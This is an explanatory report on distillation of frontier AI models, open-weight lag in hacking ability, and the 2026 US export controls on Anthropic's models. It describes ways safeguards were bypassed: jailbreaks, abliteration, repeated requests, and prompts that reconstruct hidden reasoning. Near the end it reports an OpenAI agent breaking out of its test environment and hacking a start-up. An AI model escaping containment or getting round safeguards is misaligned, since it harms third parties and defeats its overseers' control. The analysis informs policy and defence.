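Wu and colleagues discuss signed responses, which would let a customer confirm that an answer came from the official model and that nobody changed it on the way. This would help researchers, but it would also let a reseller with stolen accounts prove that the Claude it sells is real. Test purchases would be more useful if the provider made them itself. It could buy access from a shadow API, send an unusual prompt and see which account the prompt arrives from. Each purchase would expose only one account or a few, but those accounts might share cards or devices with others, and the purchases would barely affect honest customers.

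Providers could also draw some customers away from the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper access for academics, and joint projects in which a co-author in a supported country runs the queries. Neither would help a programmer in Shanghai who wants Claude for work, but many of the 187 papers came from researchers with no obvious reason to prefer an unreliable middleman. Each researcher who stops using a reseller makes the remaining traffic harder to hide.

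## Distillation and how long a restriction lasts

A customer who buys Claude through a reseller loses access when Anthropic bans the account, but an AI company that has trained its own model on Claude's answers keeps that model. Distillation can therefore spread a restricted capability to people the provider meant to exclude. Rival developers' own research can do the same, so how long a restriction lasts depends on both.

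### How a developer distils a model

The stronger model in distillation is known as the teacher, and the model that learns from it as the student. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents and other documents on the practice for an article carried as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). One paper, from November 2024, describes a small project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with OpenAI's o1 as the teacher and Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as the student. A project like this has four steps:

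1. Choose prompts. The developer picks a skill and gathers questions that call for it.
2. Collect answers. The developer sends the questions to the teacher and throws out the bad answers. The Shanghai team selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages.
3. Train the student. The student learns to produce the teacher's answers.
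4. Test it. The developer gives the student new questions and gathers more examples for the skills that are still weak.

In the third step, the student reads a question x and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

where y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t in the teacher's answer and p is the probability the student gives it. A token to which the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 90% adds 0.11. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind as the teacher would.

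A developer can also use the teacher without copying its answers. The teacher can write tens of thousands of practice tasks or grade the student's attempts against a list of criteria. The student then improves by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

The Shanghai project needed only 5,000 answers, so few that a provider would struggle to notice it. The fraudulent accounts Anthropic found had about 670 exchanges each, so eight of them could have supplied all the answers.

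### The three campaigns against Claude

The campaigns that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies in February 2026 were much larger:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, and avoiding politically censored topics |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
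| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, and using and coordinating tools |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but it collected 30 times as many exchanges as the Shanghai team kept. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Providers often hide a model's full reasoning, and such prompts can produce a substitute. In a later phase, Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

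Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider that restricts a model a month after putting it on general sale may therefore have already given a competitor a month of answers.

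### Which skills the student learns

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a student model gained from its teacher. The gain varies with the skill and with how well the developer uses the teacher's answers. Most of the available evidence is indirect and comes from tests of models whose developers the US government accuses of distillation.

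A White House memo of 23 April 2026 argued that such models look comparable on selected benchmarks but don't match the original's full performance. Some later test results fit that description. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, with Claude Opus 4.8 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On GPQA Diamond, a public set of PhD-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 90.9%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%. Copying a narrow set of skills from another model could produce this pattern, but so could training a model to do well on public benchmarks without copying from another model.

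*Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes the memo. It reports that GLM-5.1, an earlier model allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on a private cybersecurity test. The models had to find and exploit flaws that the testers had already discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Z.ai couldn't have trained its model on a private test, so the result is more convincing than a benchmark score. But it is one test, and CAISI found that even the later GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

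A student model should have the most trouble copying skills that its teacher model refuses to demonstrate. In July, the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, where models build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and achieved no complete takeovers in 41 tasks, while the leading US models averaged 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason. Claude's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a student trained on Claude's public answers would see few examples of exploits. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Moonshot may have put less work into hacking ability.

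Even if The Decoder is right, a developer can fill the gap through practice. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, credits every gain to post-training, the stage that builds particular skills after a model has learned from a huge body of text. Some of that post-training was practice at cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A practice environment can show whether the model's exploit worked, so the developer doesn't need a teacher model that will write one.

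eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at reproducing known flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On building exploits it scored 54.4%, still well behind Mythos 5 at 78.0% but more than double GLM-5.2's score two months earlier. The first result matters less than it seems to, because Opus 4.8 could already reproduce known flaws almost as well as Mythos 5.

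### Whether safeguards carry over

A provider's classifiers, monitoring and bans are outside the model, so a student model can't learn them from the model's answers. It could learn to refuse dangerous requests if the training examples included refusals, but a developer who wants the teacher's skills has good reason to remove them. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken them.

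The Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't mention a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did. In tests of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. These tests can't show whether GLM-5.2 learned its refusals from an American teacher model or from Z.ai's own safety training.

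CAISI notes that users who download the weights can remove the refusals with methods such as abliteration, which alters the weights to suppress them. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got past refusals by DeepSeek's V4-Pro just by repeating the request a few times.

### The American accusations and the Chinese reply

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent the April memo to the heads of federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that he accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models. He promised that the government would share intelligence with AI companies and help them develop defences. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) considered these measures reasonable but too weak to stop the practice, and regretted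 that the memo left out tighter limits on chip exports.

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made more specific accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleged that distillation campaigns "form the core" of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out what it spent on distilled data. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but they don't accuse it of directing them.

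The advisory alleges that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. Moonshot can't have distilled Fable for long, because the model's suspension in June meant it was publicly available for less than three weeks before Kimi K3 was released on 16 July. MiniMax's 24-hour switch suggests that a prepared company could make some use of Fable in that time, but the other 17 models probably contributed more.

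At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation to American officials as a standard technique, AsiaOne reports. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common and legal, and American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic object to the false accounts and to the use of their models' answers to build competing models, which their terms restrict.

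The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The agencies' token counts don't show how good GLM-5.3 would have been without the tokens. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, and the companies that could do so have little reason to publish the answer. GLM-5.3's gains from practice suggest that distillation is one factor among several, although a teacher model may have written some of the practice tasks.

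### Answers altered on purpose

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* lists the advisory's three recommendations: better detection and mitigation, targeted changes to responses, and intelligence sharing between organisations. The second is the most contentious. According to The Next Web, the agencies suggest that providers subtly alter answers to suspected distillers without telling them, but inform legitimate researchers.

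A banned distiller knows to open another account, but one who is secretly given slightly wrong answers may train the student model on them. A careful developer would check the answers first. Altered answers would do the least damage in coding and mathematics, where it is easy to run a program or check the solution to an equation. Coding is one of the skills Moonshot and MiniMax wanted most.

The Next Web points out that a customer the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way to know. If a provider has ten million honest customers and wrongly suspects one in 1,000, it would give worse answers to 10,000 people, none of whom would have any reason to appeal. Anthropic tried something similar by secretly limiting Fable 5's help with building language models, and dropped it within two days. Openly sending suspicious requests to a weaker model is fairer, even if it warns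 the distiller.

Just Security doubts that technical defences can deter distillers who face almost no penalty, and proposes restricting exports to the companies and then sanctioning them. The record of such restrictions is discouraging, as Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) has released some of the strongest open-weight models since the United States restricted exports to it in January 2025.

### How far open-weight models trail

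Whatever mix of distillation and original research produces them, open-weight models end a restriction most completely, because no provider can refuse a user or withdraw the model. Researchers measure their lag by finding the first closed model with the same score:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model that scored as well

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag for hacking in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get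 the best out of them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated how far open-weight models lag in general and cyber capability, and lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The latest is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general estimate, which puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

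| Source | Date | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

These figures come from different tests, so the rise from AISI's estimate to Barry's doesn't prove that the cyber gap has widened again. Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. A provider that plans a restriction around a three-month lag is therefore cautious, which makes sense when the possible harm is large.

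The particular skill a provider is restricting can also advance faster than the average suggests. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, not far above the 54.4% reported for GLM-5.3. Different testers produced the two scores, so the comparison is rough. But Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate of eight months would have put such a release in December.

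Running an open model isn't expensive either. At advertised prices, AISI's longest network attacks cost about $46 each with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

### A withheld model and a model on sale

A company has to query a model to distil it. A partner that passed on 13 million answers from Mythos Preview would have been far easier to find among the model's first 50 or so users than among the millions who use a public model. There is no sign that the hobbyists who gained access through a contractor collected answers for training.

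Withholding a model doesn't stop others from building a similar one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. CAISI found it weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits but at least as good at other hacking puzzles. Mythos Preview's lead on some tasks therefore lasted about two weeks for anyone who could get past OpenAI's safeguards, and several months for anyone who needed a model they could run without a provider.

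Anthropic's sale of Fable 5 falls between withholding a model and selling it without limits. Any customer can collect its answers on coding or law, but the classifiers block access to most of its hacking skills. If that protects those skills from distillation, open models should trail further in cyber than in general ability. Epoch AI's estimates fit this, with a lag of six to seven months in cyber and four months in general ability. But CAISI found the opposite pattern for GLM-5.2, which matched a six-month-old model overall and a four-month-old model in cyber. So it remains unclear how much longer open models take to catch up in cyber because of the classifiers.

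A withheld model also becomes easier to distil as more people get access. Opening the Mythos models to individual researchers in October helped defenders but gave distillers more accounts to borrow or steal. Anthropic could limit distillation by watching the new accounts for large, repetitive sets of prompts, although a project as small as Shanghai's would probably go undetected.

### What defenders can do with the time

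Suppose attackers will get a model like Mythos Preview after a certain number of months, and until then only defenders have it. If defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, the share left after t months is

remaining share = 0.8<sup>t</sup>

That leaves 51% of the original flaws after three months and 26% after six. Each extra month of restriction therefore removes fewer flaws than the one before, but still keeps the model from the public for a full month.

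The result depends heavily on how quickly people repair their code:

| Remaining flaws fixed each month | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

Companies that repair their own code, such as Mozilla, may do better than the top row. Volunteers who maintain open-source software are probably nearer the bottom one. By September, even Anthropic's higher count of fixed flaws was only 15% of those in its public ledger. Paying maintainers to double their rate from 5% to 10% a month would leave 53% of flaws unfixed after six months, about the same share as if the restriction lasted six months longer at the slower rate.

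Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by only two weeks. Even if defenders fixed 20% of the flaws each month, they would have fixed a tenth of them in that time. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but the company acknowledged that it can't control what people do with the weights once they are public.

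The example makes the defenders' position look better than it is. An attacker often needs only one flaw. If a company's network has ten flaws and each has an independent 26% chance of surviving six months, the chance that at least one survives is 95%. After a year at the same rate, it is about 50%. Programmers also keep adding new flaws. With 1,000 flaws at the start and 50 new ones each month, 447 would remain after six months instead of 262, and the number would never fall below 250.

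A fix also protects only the people who have installed it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the updates shipped to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to deliver updates faster as well as write more fixes, or they lose the last part of their head start.

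### Risks that shrink and risks that wait

A delay permanently reduces a risk when people use the time to fix something. An attacker who gets a strong model in October can't use it on a flaw that everyone patched in July. A hospital can likewise use the time to replace old software or make backups that an intruder can't reach.

If nobody is working to reduce a danger, delaying it prevents only the harm that would have happened during the delay, but that can still be worth a lot. If a fraud tool would cost its victims $10 million a month, keeping it from criminals for six months saves $60 million, even if the fraud then begins at the full rate.

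A delay does much less to prevent a rare catastrophe. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each month that someone uses a freely available model to start an epidemic. Over ten years, the total risk is 11.3%. Withholding the model for the first six months lowers it to 10.8%. If governments and laboratories also use those six months to halve the monthly chance, the total falls to 5.5%.

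## When a government decides who may use a model

Anthropic itself chose to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

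### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it.

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which AI models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber skills. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a framework under which a developer could do three things:

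1. Ask the government whether a model under development would count as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. Choose, together with the government, which partners get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. Because the test is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is over the threshold. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These are some of the defenders that Project Glasswing had mostly missed.

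The order does not allow this section to be used to require a licence to develop or release a model. The Commerce Department used a different law to impose that requirement on Anthropic.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic then needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick didn't explain the security concern in any detail.

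Americans in the United States could still legally use Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. It left its other models running.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions could use the model again. The letter didn't mention Fable 5.

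Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Here is how the changes affected different users:

| User | Legal position on 12 June | In practice from 12 June | After 26 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American in the US, using Fable 5 | Allowed | No access | No access | Access |
| Canadian in Canada, using Fable 5 | Licence needed | No access | No access | Access |
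| Approved US organisation, using Mythos 5 | Allowed, except for foreign staff | No access | Access, including foreign staff | Access |
| Foreign Glasswing partner, using Mythos 5 | Licence needed | No access | No access | Still waiting |

The more dangerous model came back first because it had few users, all known by name. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, but almost anyone could open an account.

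Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments, taken from Lutnick's final letter, that Anthropic made in exchange for the lifting of the controls. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In a more detailed account, Anthropic said it had promised government testers early access to its models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It had also agreed to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them.

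Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and didn't promise a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane represented a customer that sued the government over the order, so it isn't neutral, but the passage it quotes from the letter is as open-ended as it claims.

The government still influenced access after the controls ended, as the foreign Glasswing partners in the last row show. Commerce no longer required a licence for them, but Anthropic was still working with officials on when they could have Mythos 5. They had to wait again for Mythos 5.1 in September.

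### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account. In Rozenshtein's summary, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the method gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a reluctant last resort.

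Amazon's report also convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to more dangerous skills would soon follow, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. This concern is the government's best argument, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's skill at writing exploits. A government doesn't have to wait until someone attacks a hospital with such an exploit before it acts.

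But the evidence was about a much smaller problem. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. By its account, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and its later retest found that weaker models could do the same. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no provider could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such jailbreaks.

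Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but many outsiders agreed with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order.

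The two sides also disagree about what happened before 12 June. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the problem, the government had tried a milder remedy first. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick when his department had first raised the matter, and whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to respond (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

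Some people suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a security risk in a dispute over the use of the company's models in war. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. This does not prove that Commerce meant to punish Anthropic, but the suspicion would have been much easier to dismiss if Commerce had tested several companies' models and published one standard for all of them.

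The threat of a serious jailbreak justified asking for better safeguards, and Anthropic produced a new classifier in about two weeks. It's hard to see why everyone had to lose access to Fable in the meantime, even for work unrelated to security. The government could reply that Anthropic moved quickly only because its models were offline, and nobody can rule that out.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

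Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Such letters usually name specific customers, and none had previously covered all foreigners everywhere.

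Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second has some relevance because Mythos would probably interest a Chinese intelligence service, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian software developer should need a licence.

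Whichever ground applies, there has to be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses deemed exports, which occur when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to India. But a person who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, without receiving the model's code or weights.

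Commerce had long held that remote use of software is not an export as long as the user receives no technology or source code. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown points out that these opinions were still on Commerce's website in June 2026. In 2016, Commerce added that merely having potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

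| What the government controls | Who needs a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with them | The weights stay on the provider's servers, so ordinary users are unaffected |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive such answers | The government has to identify the controlled items that an answer helps someone make or use |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Commerce had said for years that remote use was not an export |

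The legal case is strongest for controlling the weights, but that would mainly lock out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. Controlling dangerous answers comes closest to the government's concern, but Lutnick's letter named the two models and didn't mention particular answers.

According to the Harvard essay, Commerce will probably argue that using a model amounts to receiving its technology because of the risk of distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source code.

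The comparison supports limits on bulk collection much better than a ban on every foreign user. Chinese companies have collected millions of Claude's answers, so distillation is a real risk. But a single answer reveals almost nothing about how to build Claude, and most foreign users will never try to copy it.

Other laws are no better suited to restricting who may use a model. The Treasury already uses its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but those powers exclude informational materials, which may include an AI model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a temporary control on all models above a stated technical threshold. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence, though Commerce would still have to show that using a model remotely is an export.

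### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill to give Commerce this power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought Commerce needed new authority. That is reasonable, although legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

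According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. There must also be at least negligence about this use. Under this definition, a call from a developer in Toronto to a model on a server in Virginia would count as remote access if the model were a controlled item, and so would a call from a French citizen in New York.

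The bill's sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. The bill lets Commerce decide which items, countries and uses to cover, so Commerce could in principle apply it to chips and not to models. Commerce could also use the bill to repeat the June order on a firmer legal basis. At the end of July the bill was waiting for a vote in the Senate, where an earlier version had stalled. Freshfields thought it had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

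Commerce didn't need the bill to make its November rule on data centres with Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule controls the chips, so Commerce doesn't have to claim that a customer's request to a data centre is an export. The rule doesn't settle whether a foreigner who asks Claude a question is receiving an export.

### OpenAI's approved customers

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that only a "small group of trusted partners" could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had limited the release at the government's request. ABC News reported that the administration had approved the customers, who numbered roughly 20. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation.

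OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider release in the coming weeks. In a statement quoted by ABC News, it said it didn't want this sort of government approval to become the permanent norm. OpenAI judged that Sol was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. The company accepted that there might be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined Sol with other tools.

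This was much less disruptive than what happened to Anthropic. Nobody had built a product on Sol yet, so nobody lost a service they depended on. A provider can also easily enforce a list of 20 customers. If a government has doubts about a model, it makes sense to raise them before launch.

The drawback is that outsiders could see almost nothing of the process. OpenAI didn't name the customers, so a security company that wanted Sol couldn't know whether anyone had considered it. It's also hard to tell how voluntary the arrangement was. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of an export order, backed by criminal penalties, makes the voluntary framework coercive in practice. OpenAI had an obvious reason to agree to the request, because two weeks earlier Commerce had forced its main rival to withdraw two models. But it might have agreed anyway, as it had been releasing cyber models in stages since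 April.

Restricting who may use a model does not prevent harm it causes before it has customers. In July, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked a technology start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), which identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. In August, another member, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill, and pushed for a committee to take it up in September, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

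A kill switch and a containment rule address a different danger from the one in Lutnick's letter. A kill switch could stop a model for everyone, which Commerce had in effect already done in June. It wouldn't help officials decide whether a hospital in Ohio or a bank in Toronto should have access to a model that works as intended.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a US legal software company, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it.

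Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law, and that Fable and its answers might be informational materials. Legion had done nothing wrong and had no part in the talks that would decide when it regained access to the model.

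Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes. That made sense for Legion, but the court never decided whether using a model is an export. Commerce could send a similar letter, and the affected company would have to begin the argument again. An 18-day restriction may always end before a court can rule on it, so ordinary lawsuits offer customers little protection.

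### What happened to allies

Under the June order, a British government tester needed a licence, just as a Russian hacker would have. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet Commerce made no general exception for allied governments. The second letter didn't restore access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's international partners either.

Allies had been getting access through Glasswing, whose members reportedly included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so even if foreign partners lost the newest model, Anthropic could legally let them keep the older Mythos Preview, which was already very good at writing exploits.

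The UK institute had access as a tester, which gives Anthropic something in return, while the EU agency reportedly came in as one of many partners. In both cases, access depended on a company and on a foreign government that could withdraw its consent at short notice. A country that plans to use such a model to protect its power grid needs either a firmer agreement or a second model it can switch to.

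Export law lets the government treat allies and adversaries differently. The deemed-export rule assigns each foreign national to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and the military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited covers only certain countries. Commerce could have exempted Canadians and Britons, but Anthropic would still have had to identify them, so an exemption for named organisations would have been more useful.

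### Attributes a provider can check

The second letter was easier to carry out than the first because it dealt with organisations. Anthropic already knew who its Glasswing partners were and could put them on an allow list. It didn't have to ask an American power company which of its engineers were foreign, since the exemption included foreign engineers.

Nationality is hard to check. US export rules don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so an Indian citizen with a green card was free to use Fable. A passport check would wrongly reject that person unless the provider also asked for proof of permanent residence. Many people verify their identity with a driving licence, which doesn't usually establish citizenship. Business accounts are even harder to check, because hundreds of employees and their software agents may share one key.

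An order can be written around attributes of very different quality:

| Attribute | How a provider could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named account or organisation | Compare the account with a list | Someone may share or steal the account |
| Completed identity check | Look at the account's record | Many honest users have never had one |
| Location of the request | Look up the network address | Easy to disguise |
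| Country of ownership | Search company registers | Slow, and registers may be wrong |
| Nationality of each user | Collect documents from everyone | Excludes people without papers and misses shared accounts |
| Purpose | Monitor requests | Attackers and defenders may ask for the same thing |

Only the first three are practical for an urgent order, and location is too weak to use alone. If Commerce had limited Mythos 5 on 12 June to a list of approved organisations, Anthropic could have complied that evening without shutting out the defenders on the list. No list could have worked for Fable, which had hundreds of millions of potential users. Restricting dangerous requests would have suited it better than restricting who could use it.

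### Notice and the effect on customers

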